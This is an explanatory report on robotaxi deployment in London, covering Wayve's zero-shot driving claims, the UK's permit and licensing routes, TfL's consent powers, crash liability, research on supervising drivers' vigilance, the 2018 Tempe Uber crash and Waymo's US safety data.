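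Waymo reports 200 million of those miles on public roads, far more than Wayve. It sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities, while Wayve's London passengers still travel with a supervising driver. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its whole system can work without a human at the wheel, but it can't show how much lidar and maps contribute, because Waymo has not run a comparable service without them.

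### Where the two designs have converged

The contrast was sharper in 2017, when Wayve began. Kendall now concedes that every serious developer uses deep learning somewhere in its system. Waymo told Shirouzu that it uses end-to-end AI too but keeps rules and maps because end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Waymo also uses its own generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, to prepare its software for rare events, much as Wayve uses GAIA (Waymo, 2026).

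Wayve has added radar to cars that once relied on cameras, and a safety map to the network. Autocar reports that Nissan will fit a lidar unit to its car that uses Wayve's software, with the aim of later letting drivers look away from the road on motorways.

The companies still disagree about whether a car needs hand-written rules and a detailed map while driving. Kendall argues that hybrid systems can combine the worst of both approaches and add cost. But Waymo's hybrid is the one carrying passengers without a driver, which counts against the strong form of his argument. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shirouzu that Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that may succeed. He expects it will take at least another decade to deploy driverless cars safely across the United States.

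### The 500-city claim

Wayve's main evidence for adaptability is the AI-500 Roadshow, a 2025 tour in which its cars visited over 500 cities in North America, Europe and Japan. Wayve (2026) says it was the first developer to drive "zero-shot" on that scale. Zero-shot means that a model performs a task in a new setting without further training on data from that setting. Wayve used one model throughout and did not adjust it for any city before testing there.

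By Wayve's count, the model had no local data for 219 of those cities, less than 10 kilometres of driving for 260, and less than 100 kilometres for a further 81. City AM therefore exaggerated when it reported that Wayve had tested in more than 500 cities without first collecting local data. A few kilometres of driving would teach a network little about a city, however, so this weakens the claim only slightly.

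Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), a report on the first 90 cities of the roadshow, includes London among the places where the model was tested. It also lists London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo as the bases of the fleets that supplied the model's training data. A drive in London is therefore little evidence of how the software copes with an unfamiliar city, even if it needed no special adjustment. Of the 90 cities, 62 per cent were new to Wayve's test fleet, but only 14 per cent, about 13 cities, had no prior data at all. The later stages must have been a stricter test, since they contributed most of the 219.

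The model was also familiar with many of the countries. In March 2025, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's software drove almost as well in the United States as in Britain after 500 hours of additional American data. That is a small amount of data for a country with different signs and traffic on the other side of the road, but the report also implies that the software drove less well without it. The roadshow shows that the software can drive in a new city without training there, but not that it can do the same in a new country.

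Humans supervised the driving. Wayve reported more than 10,000 hours of "supervised AI driving" in the first 90 cities, an average of about 111 hours per city. Half of that time was in dense urban areas. In its two accounts, Wayve does not state how often the supervisors took over, how far the cars drove in each city or how it chose the routes. Its count of 500 cities therefore doesn't show how much help the cars needed.

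Supervisors had to help on some of Wayve's drives that year. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a reporter's demonstration ride in downtown Detroit in September 2025. At a junction, a construction worker signalled to the car how to proceed. The car stayed where it was until the supervisor behind the wheel gestured back and took over.

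## The two legal routes for a robotaxi in London

A Wayve car carrying passengers in London must have a human behind the wheel because TfL has licensed it as a minicab. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this was a choice between two legal routes. A company can license its cars as private hire vehicles and keep a driver in each one, as Uber and Wayve did, or it can apply for an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, which allows rides with nobody in the driving seat. Applications for the permit opened on 15 May 2026, but by early September no company had completed even the first stage in London.

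### The private hire licences

TfL licenses Uber as the operator that takes the bookings, and it licenses each supervising driver and each car separately. *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 6 August that TfL had granted the car licences under its one-year trial approval for up to 15 vehicles.

TfL has since described its decision more narrowly. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that TfL said on 28 September it had cleared modifications to as many as 15 cars for trials. The modified cars keep their private hire licences, so a Wayve Mustang is legally a modified minicab, and TfL did not have to decide whether the software could drive safely on its own. TaxiPoint reported that Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, told the London Assembly that no autonomous vehicle could currently meet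 the private hire requirements. Lord was discussing fully driverless services, whereas Wayve's cars meet the requirements because they have drivers.

A company that only wants to test a car needs no permit. The rules are in a code of practice for trials that dates from 2019. Simon Connick, a deputy director at the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, explained them in a letter to the London Assembly, *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (2026). A company may test on any public road if the car is roadworthy and insured, and if someone with the right driving licence is ready, able and willing to take control. The code also asks companies to train those people, record data, work with local authorities and emergency services, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the trial is acceptably safe. The code isn't legally binding, but a court may consider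 whether a company followed it.

The code itself does not require anyone in the driving seat. The person ready to take control may be outside the car, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities. Trials that carry passengers have a driver because they must also comply with the ordinary licensing rules. Popa explains that those rules make the driver legally responsible even while the software is driving. For the same reason, the government does not count the cars in these trials as "self-driving", whatever level of automation their makers claim.

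### Applying for a driverless permit

The permit comes from Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (AV Act), and the details are in regulations, SI 2026/439. The Department for Transport laid these before Parliament on 23 April 2026 after a consultation that drew 169 responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). The same day, the minister responsible, Simon Lightwood, promised MPs independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement of safety in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). The regulations took effect on 15 May without needing a vote. A House of Lords committee then drew them to the House's special attention, as UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records. Connick confirms the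 May date, though some press reports said applications opened in early June.

An automated service that resembles a taxi, minicab or bus does not yet need a permit, although the law firm Burges Salmon describes permits as a requirement for any such service. The Wayve service runs without one. The government lets companies use the older licences during the pilot, but warns in its guidance that they may be "difficult and cumbersome" to use. It expects permits to become effectively compulsory once the full AV Act applies.

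Part 5 also allows permits for trials with a human at the wheel. However, DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* invites applications only from companies that plan to carry passengers without a supervising driver. In practice, it appears that a company would use private hire licences to run a supervised service and the permit to run a driverless one.

An application for a London service involves these steps:

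1. The company discusses its plans with TfL. These talks have no legal status and no time limit, and the company can change its plans in response.
2. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicle types for the UK, assesses whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. If it can, the government lists the car under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The listing may cover only certain streets or weather conditions.
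3. DVSA assesses the service. The company submits plans for its operations, for safety and for handling incidents, along with evidence of its finances and its arrangements for data, safeguarding and accessibility. DVSA reviews the documents, visits the operation and inspects the vehicles. It can do this while the VCA is assessing the car.
4. DVSA asks TfL for consent. It also consults the emergency services and any traffic authorities, such as London boroughs, that the permit would substantially affect.
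5. If TfL consents, DVSA decides whether to grant the permit and which conditions to attach.

A permit applies to a particular operator, area and set of vehicles. Within those limits, the ordinary taxi and private hire laws do not apply, so the operator does not need a licensed driver in the car. Every permit holder must publish reports on how it protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people. Before granting a permit, DVSA must also consider how much the service would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. A small trial could therefore strengthen an operator's application by adding to that understanding, even if it carried few people.

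Permits can last up to five years, but the government plans to grant the first ones for about 12 to 18 months, Digital Policy Alert reports. An operator can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. The holder of a 12-month permit would have to apply after six to ten months of service, with little experience to present if the launch had been slow.

### TfL's power to refuse

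TfL has six weeks from the day of DVSA's request to answer it. Under section 85 of the AV Act, TfL is treated as having consented if it does not answer in that time or if it refuses without giving written reasons.

Parliament set no criteria for the decision. In *Automated passenger service permits*, the government suggests that authorities consider:

- whether the service fits local transport and environmental policies
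- where the cars will operate, pick up and drop off passengers, park and charge
- how much they will drive around empty between trips
- how many cars there will be, and of what type
- the hours of service and the links with public transport
- how well the applicant has consulted the people affected

TfL could therefore refuse a service because it conflicted with the Mayor's Transport Strategy or because the fleet was too big. It does not have to judge whether the car drives safely, which is the job of the VCA and DVSA. But the guidance does not prevent it from considering safety, and the Assembly's Transport Committee wants it to apply strict safety standards. If TfL refused a service on safety grounds after the VCA had found the car safe, it would have to explain in writing why London warranted a different conclusion.

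A refusal ends the application, and the legislation provides no specific right of appeal. An applicant could use TfL's complaints procedures and could probably also seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision.

TfL can only give or refuse consent. It can't attach conditions, because DVSA issues the permit. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the Transport Committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", as Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*.

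Calderato was right about conditions but slightly understated TfL's later role. If an operator wants to add cars, DVSA has to ask TfL for consent again. DVSA must also notify TfL and consider its views before changing, suspending or withdrawing a permit on its own initiative. In early talks, TfL could tell a company that it would accept 20 cars but refuse 200, and the company could not start with 20 and add the rest later without TfL's agreement. But TfL cannot withdraw its consent. If the 20 cars began blocking buses, TfL could complain to DVSA but could not order them off the road.

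### Who is liable for a crash

Suppose a Wayve car on a supervised ride turns across a cyclist's path and hits them. The software was steering, but the person supervising it is legally the driver. The police could investigate the driver for careless driving, and the cyclist would normally claim from the car's insurer by showing that the driver was at fault. If the driver argued that there was no time to intervene, a court would have to decide how quickly a careful person should react to a car that had been driving well until then.

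A driverless ride under a pilot permit would have no driver to blame for a crash. Under the 2018 Act, the insurer is liable for an accident that a listed vehicle causes while driving itself. An injured cyclist would have to show that the car caused the crash, but not that a person had driven badly. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. Passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves.

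The police and local authorities will deal with traffic offences in the usual way during the pilot, for example by sending a penalty charge notice to the car's registered keeper. This works for illegal parking but is less suited to dangerous driving, for which the law normally punishes the person driving.

Once the full AV Act applies, as planned for the second half of 2027, vehicle authorisation will replace the 2018 list, and the law will place duties on two new kinds of company. An authorised self-driving entity, probably the software developer or the carmaker, will have to ensure that the vehicle meets the required standards and continues to do so. A no-user-in-charge operator will oversee trips with nobody responsible in the driving seat and will have to detect and respond to problems. One company may hold both roles. In the Wayve service, Wayve might be the authorised entity and Uber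 or a fleet company the operator, but they could divide the roles differently.

| | Supervised ride now | Driverless ride in the pilot | Driverless ride under the full AV Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official check that the car can drive alone | None required | VCA assessment and listing | Authorisation |
| Who answers for the driving | Supervising driver | Permit holder and its partners | Authorised self-driving entity |
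| Who responds to problems on the trip | Supervising driver | Permit holder and its partners | No-user-in-charge operator |
| Penalties for traffic offences | Ordinary enforcement | Ordinary enforcement | New civil penalties |

The APS permit will continue alongside these roles but will matter less for safety. During the pilot, the permit holder and its partners must also update software and maintain vehicles. The government expects permits after 2027 to deal mainly with passenger service, including safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality.

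Authorised vehicles will have to be at least as safe as "competent and careful human drivers", in the words of IoTA, a professional body for transport managers. British law already applies this standard to motorists, who commit careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

The standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Developers usually compare their cars with the average driver. The trade association techUK, for example, cites international data showing that self-driving cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than the average human driver. A reduction that large may well meet the stricter standard too, but to show this a company would need to know how often careful drivers crash. Nobody records crashes by how careful the driver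 usually is, so regulators will have to estimate that rate or judge the car's behaviour in particular situations.

### Why nobody used the permit in September

The government had promised driverless pilots by spring 2026, but its own timetable made that almost impossible. Even if a company had applied on 15 May and DVSA had passed the request to TfL the same day, TfL would have had until 25 June to reply, and the VCA would also have needed time to assess the car. A company could have met the target only if every public body had acted much faster than the rules required.

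The permit was still unused in September. According to Kersley, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it had refused to produce the guidance companies needed to launch. TfL had already published a paper on automated vehicles that named five areas where it wanted self-driving services to produce good results for Londoners. But a company preparing an application also needs to know how many cars TfL will accept, in which parts of London, and what evidence it will want.

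The missing guidance did not legally prevent anyone from applying. The AV Act does not require TfL to publish any, and the six-week limit would have applied once DVSA asked for consent, so an operator could have tried to force a decision. But the companies had good commercial reasons to wait. TfL could refuse on almost any reasonable ground, and the operator would have had no simple way to appeal. Trying to force a decision would also have antagonised the authority whose consent the operator needed for every later expansion.

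Kersley spent two weeks interviewing current and former TfL insiders, the companies and researchers, and concluded that the real story was "a lot more complex" than the one in the national press. Kersley also attributes the delay to disputes within TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party. Kersley's account is better evidence than one set of anonymous briefings because it draws on several sides. But everyone involved had a reason to blame someone else. The companies would rather people blamed TfL's paperwork than their software, while TfL would rather they blamed the software.

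The limits of the technology could have delayed the service even if TfL had published its guidance in May, because a company must first convince the VCA that its car can drive itself safely. If a company had passed that test and was waiting only for TfL, that would be strong evidence that the guidance caused the delay, but none has announced that it is in that position.

Politics may also have played a part. Shihao Fu, an analyst at the market research firm IDTechEx, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Irish Times) that regulators were cautious partly because robotaxis could affect the jobs of London's more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers. Fu said politics "can definitely affect the speed of deployment even if the technology is ready".

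Accounts also differ on how far the companies had got. In July, techUK referred to pilot applications already before TfL. Wright reported on 15 October that none of the three prospective operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied to DVSA. techUK was probably counting informal talks, which can go on for months before a company applies.

### Who should decide

TfL is only a "consenting authority" for driverless services, in the words of the London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026). In its October 2026 report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, the Assembly's Transport Committee argued that the government should transfer to TfL the power to grant permits. According to EconoTimes, the committee wants TfL to be able to issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full AV Act applies. The committee regards the current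 arrangement as suitable only for small early trials.

TfL would have less control over Wayve's cars if they ran without drivers under an APS permit. In the current service, which uses trained drivers, TfL promised to "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised", according to The Irish Times, and it can do so because it licenses the cars. Under an APS permit, it would have to ask DVSA to act.

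The government argues that national control gives consistent safety standards and keeps expertise in one place. Connick writes that this approach follows a recommendation of the Law Commissions, independent bodies that advise on law reform. The commissions found that existing licence categories fit driverless vehicles badly. A car club rents out cars, while a minicab firm provides a driver, but this distinction no longer holds when a rented car can drive itself to the customer's destination. Connick told the Assembly there were "no plans to change these roles" but that the government would keep them under review.

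Safety is a strong reason to approve vehicles nationally, because having dozens of councils test the same software would be wasteful and most could not do it well. But the VCA already does this separately from the permit, and could continue to under the committee's proposal. The government itself expects permits after 2027 to concentrate on matters such as safeguarding and punctuality, which TfL already handles for minicabs. The case for national permits will therefore weaken when the full Act applies.

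A better reason to keep permits national is that services may cross local boundaries. If permits were local, an operator running from London into Surrey could face different fleet limits and reporting rules in each area. Under the present system, it would still need consent from every licensing authority on its route, but DVSA would issue one permit with one set of conditions. The government does not expect cross-boundary services during the pilot, so this will matter later.

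techUK also wants consistency, and asks TfL to follow national guidelines and avoid rules that differ from those elsewhere. It accepts that local authorities should decide on "service-level questions" once national bodies have approved the vehicle. Its main request is practical: TfL should publish its expectations as early as possible and train its staff to deal with the technology.

BusinessLDN, which represents large employers in the capital, makes a similar case in Richardson (2026), *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*. It wants clear assessment criteria, an indication of how long decisions will take, and rules based on outcomes rather than methods. It warns that companies may otherwise launch in other cities first. Richardson treats the arrival of autonomous vehicles as inevitable and says London can choose only how to introduce them. The committee,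 however, said it had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome the services at all. It wants the city to start with its transport problems and then ask whether the technology can help.

BusinessLDN and the committee both want comprehensive data-sharing, and both worry about the miles that cars drive empty. BusinessLDN asks for strong controls on those miles, while the committee recommends compulsory monitoring. A company could plan around a strict rule if TfL published it in advance, and might prefer that to discovering an unwritten rule only after being refused. The harder disagreement is over TfL's power after a launch. A fleet cap that TfL could lower would help it deal with congestion, but would make investors less willing to pay for depots and cars that might have to stand idle.

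### Developments since October 2026

The Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, has since joined the campaign for more local control. According to EconoTimes, the Guardian reported on 1 November that Khan was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles and had raised the possibility of a cap. He gave no figure. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had taken no public position on robotaxis when the Wayve service began, though Wright cites a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was uneasy about the speed of the rollout. Wright supports the committee's proposal and expects it to appeal to Burnham, who advocates devolution. The government has not announced any change to the permit system.

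On 3 December the Assembly called on Khan and TfL to study a different model, in which public transport would lead the use of autonomous vehicles (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). This request does not affect applications for private robotaxi services.

TfL was still drafting its consent guidance in mid-October. The committee noted that TfL had promised to publish it but had given no timeframe. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that TfL had finished the guidance, that any company had formally applied to DVSA, or that DVSA had granted a permit. Waymo now looks unable to meet its aim of offering driverless passenger rides in London by the end of the year. If DVSA had asked TfL for consent on 5 December, TfL could have taken until 15 January 2027 to answer.

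## What the supervising driver does and what is known about safety

As long as the law requires someone in the driving seat, the London service's safety record reflects the performance of both the driver and the software. If the cars go a year without hurting anyone, the software may have driven well, the drivers may have caught its mistakes, or 15 cars may not have covered enough miles for a serious crash to be likely.

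### The driver's task

Applicants for a TfL minicab driver's licence must pass a medical, a criminal record check and tests of English, route planning and the safety rules. None of these checks assesses whether a person can watch a car drive itself for hours and step in at the right moment. The companies are responsible for training drivers to do this. They describe the drivers as trained but do not appear to have published what the training covers or how long it takes.

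Wayve's job advert for test drivers, *Vehicle Safety Operator*, lists monitoring the AI, responding to hazards and giving feedback on how the software drove. The licensed drivers on Uber trips may have fewer engineering duties, but they also have to monitor the AI and respond to hazards.

The supervising driver's hardest task is deciding when to take over. Suppose someone steps onto a zebra crossing ahead of a car doing 20 miles per hour. A gentle stop, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 20 metres, and an emergency stop, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 5. If the car is 20 metres away and has not braked, the driver cannot yet tell whether the software has missed the pedestrian or will brake a little harder than usual. The car covers the next 15 metres in 1.7 seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice that it still isn't braking, decide to act and get a foot on the brake.

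If the driver always steps in at 20 metres, the pedestrian will be safe, but engineers will never see what the software would have done. Waiting gives engineers better data but leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash. With passengers in the car and people on the crossing, the driver should step in early.

In cars like these, the driver usually takes control by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a button. The government's code of practice for trials asks companies to record the car's speed, its steering and braking commands, and whether it was in automated or manual mode, so that investigators can tell who or what was in control. The law holds the supervising driver responsible in both modes.

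### Why watching is harder than driving

Wright reports in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?* that Caroline Russell, who chairs the Assembly's Transport Committee, took a 15-minute Wayve trip in June and found it "very smooth, really quite dull". The trip reassured Russell, but a dull ride makes it harder for the supervising driver to stay attentive.

Psychologists have measured the problem since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second and press a key whenever it jumped two, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

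A supervising driver may rarely have to step in. At an average of 12 miles per hour, an eight-hour shift covers 96 miles. If the driver had to step in once every 100 miles, a rate chosen for illustration, that would be about once a shift.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A driver's task is different, since a real street has plenty of other things to look at and a pedestrian in the road is easier to see than a hidden tool. The direction of the effect is still a concern as driving software improves, because each improvement makes the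 remaining failures rarer and so possibly easier to miss.

Other researchers have timed how long people take to resume driving. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 20 miles per hour, a car travels 24 metres in that time. People were faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised, and slower when they were holding a phone or other device. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator choose when to take over after a request, with no emergency. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road, but the slowest took more than 25.

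Supervising drivers in London may react faster than these times, since a trained driver with hands near the wheel should take over sooner than someone reading a magazine in a simulator. They may also react more slowly, because in most of the experiments an alarm told people to take over. When the software doesn't detect its own failure, as with the unnoticed pedestrian, no alarm sounds and the driver has to spot the problem before taking over.

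*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Trent Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment closer to the supervising driver's situation. The researchers told 76 people to supervise a real car on a test track. The car drove almost perfectly for up to half an hour and then headed for an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people, or 28 per cent, hit it. They were watching the obstacle, and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel, but they crashed because they expected the car to avoid it.

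The people in Victor's experiment were not professional supervisors, so the 28 per cent figure can't be applied to London. But the result undermines the common assumption that a driver who is looking ahead is ready to intervene. Reporters in London described some drivers holding their hands over the wheel and others resting them in their laps. Keeping hands near the wheel saves a fraction of a second, which helps only if the driver has already concluded that the car is making a mistake.

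### The Tempe crash of 2018

This kind of supervision failed on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's own software, and the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone at the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

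- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg. The car was doing about 44 miles per hour.
- Over the next four seconds the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times. After each switch it discarded the earlier positions, so it could not work out that the object was crossing the road.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car braking for false alarms.
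- 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez took hold of the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked after the collision.

At 44 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. An attentive driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard could have stopped in roughly half that distance, though Herzberg would have been harder for a human to see in the dark than for radar to detect. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

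Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for about a third of the trip. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and blamed Uber for the conditions that allowed it. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the footage from the cameras pointed at drivers. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

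Uber stopped testing for nine months. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Steve Kenner, who ran product safety for Uber's self-driving unit, told a US government workshop in June 2019 that the unit was developing a safety case (a written argument that a system is safe) around principles such as "fail-safe" and "trustworthy" (Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*). The unit also joined the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body that develops safety practices.

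Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and no longer wrote driving software.

The London cars mostly travel at 20 or 30 miles per hour, and a passenger would notice a driver watching a phone. Both differences lower the risk compared with Uber's 2018 tests, but each car again has only one supervisor. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have said publicly how long each supervisor's stint lasts, whether a camera tracks the driver's gaze, or who looks at the footage, all of which matter given the NTSB's findings.

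### What the companies have published about London

Wayve's main public claim covers its whole history of testing. Sarah Gates, a Wayve vice president, told the Assembly's Transport Committee on 24 June, "We have never had a serious incident in the UK", and added that the company had operated there since 2018 (Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles*). This is encouraging but hard to assess, because Gates did not define "serious" or give the number of miles. A clean record over ten million miles would mean much more than one over half a million. Test drivers were also on board throughout.

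Uber has published more about its safety standards than about results. Wayve says that any autonomous vehicle on Uber's network must meet all of Uber's safety guidelines. Uber first issued these in 2022 and revised them in 2025 after three years of working with partners. Uber (2025) includes an appendix on testing a system as it moves towards driverless operation. Uber explains in *Standing Up for Safety* that it reviews a partner's approach to safety before allowing the partner's cars on the network. It presumably reviewed Wayve's, but there is no public sign of what it found.

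Wayve has a safety case. Its job advert for a *Robotaxi Safety Programme Lead*, which expired in July 2026, describes turning the safety case and the company's safety management system into a plan for robotaxi services. BSI's *PAS 1881:2020*, a national specification, sets out what the safety case for a British trial should cover.

Other developers have published shortened versions of their safety cases. The *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* covers an earlier London trial. TRL, a transport research company that also wrote the BSI specification, wrote it as an independent assessor. Neither Wayve nor Uber appears to have published a similar document for the Uber service. Such a document would let outsiders check which hazards Wayve had considered and how it expected the supervising driver to deal with them.

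Uber and Wayve don't appear to have published the number of collisions in London, the miles driven or the number of times drivers have taken over. They probably have all three figures, since the trial code asks them to record when the car switches between automated and manual driving.

As of 5 December 2026, there were no public reports of anyone being injured in a crash with a Wayve car since paid rides began. The best-documented incident remains the braking for a van's doors, in which the driver took over for a few seconds. But Britain has no public register of crashes involving automated cars, so a minor collision in London might come to light only if someone photographed it. In the United States, federal regulators have required companies to report these crashes since 2021, and they publish the reports.

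On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car left a queue of traffic on the Old Kent Road to turn right and collided with an oncoming motorbike. A photograph spread online, and many people took it as proof that autonomous vehicles are dangerous, according to a newsletter article on robotaxis and congestion (O'Malley, 2026). A photograph of one collision cannot show how often such collisions happen, or whether a human driver would have avoided this one.

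Another case shows why the driving mode matters. A Waymo car drove into a police cordon in Harlesden, and Highways News' *Trial and error* (2026) reported that the Green Party in Brent called for the trial to stop. Waymo replied that the car would have recognised the danger and stopped if it had been in fully autonomous mode, according to DMNews (2026). If Waymo is right, a human driver made the mistake in a car that people associate with robots. Waymo's claim rests on its own analysis, which outsiders cannot repeat.

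### The evidence from driverless services in the United States

The strongest evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, because it already runs them on a large scale. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares the company's crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars drove those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of January 2025.

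To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, Kusano and colleagues used police crash records for similar vehicles on similar kinds of roads in the same cities, adjusted for injury crashes that people never report. The data on Waymo's crashes came from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. Per mile, Waymo's cars had roughly 80 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury, and roughly 80 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off. They had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury, though this figure depends on only a handful of Waymo crashes and could be quite inaccurate.

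The gap was widest at junctions, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. It also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The researchers compared 11 types of crash and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse.

Most of the researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage figures. The journal's reviewers could examine the methods but would not normally audit those figures. The cities are mostly warm and have little or no snow. The benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful one. 56.7 million miles is also too few to compare deaths, since Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on their roads.

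Insurance data also support the result. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline from human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. These claims can include crashes that had no police report, but they leave out crashes that nobody blamed on Waymo's cars.

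US regulators have still found faults. Highways Magazine reports that Waymo recalled 672 cars to update their software after an empty one hit a utility pole in May 2024. Investigators closed the related inquiry after the recalls but kept open two others about the safety of children, including one into a car that drove around a stopped school bus. A fleet with a low average crash rate can still make a particular, dangerous mistake that engineers need to fix.

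### Whether the American record applies to London

Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, told the London Assembly that the operators' safety claims were open to question. The Assembly's Transport Committee featured his evidence prominently in its October report. The committee had also heard of cars hesitating or making unexpected manoeuvres in ways that put others at risk, and was "unconvinced" that results from American cities would carry over to London's road network.

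Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic, gives a fuller but second-hand account in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026). He reports that Tumlin described cars that were so cautious they stopped in the middle of the road, unable to decide what to do, and that repeatedly had trouble with emergency vehicles. Wolmar himself had cycled past a car in London that was stuck in a one-way street because it couldn't determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

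Crash statistics can miss harm that robotaxis cause indirectly. If a stalled robotaxi forces a cyclist into faster traffic and a van hits the cyclist, the crash record may not mention the robotaxi. Cars running the same software can also all fail at once, which human drivers rarely do. Crash statistics would not count what happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the SFCTA, a local transport authority.

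Wolmar goes too far, though, when he calls the companies' safety claims "flimsy in the extreme" on the grounds that they measure only collision avoidance. Kusano and colleagues counted injuries, by severity and by the type of person hurt. Comparing robotaxis with other cars can't settle Wolmar's better argument, that people who switch from the bus to a robotaxi may face a higher risk, however well it drives, because bus passengers are safer than car passengers.

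Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor, told the committee that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London". Khastgir repeated this in August in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, but welcomed the supervised trial and called the human supervisor an essential backstop. Khastgir is concerned that the data used to train and test the software may not represent the people and situations it will encounter, particularly pedestrians and cyclists.

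Kendall, explaining how much Wayve had achieved, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. These differences also make American results a weaker guide to safety in London. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, had made this argument a year earlier in a mailing-list post, *Waymo cars coming to London* (2025). Ladkin accepted that Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers was valid where it had collected the data, but noted that San Francisco is not full of cyclists as London is.

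If Waymo has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in America, its injury crash rate is a fifth of theirs. That rate, relative to local human drivers, would have to be five times as high in London for the advantage to disappear. This seems unlikely for a company that tests in a city before opening there, though a smaller advantage is quite possible.

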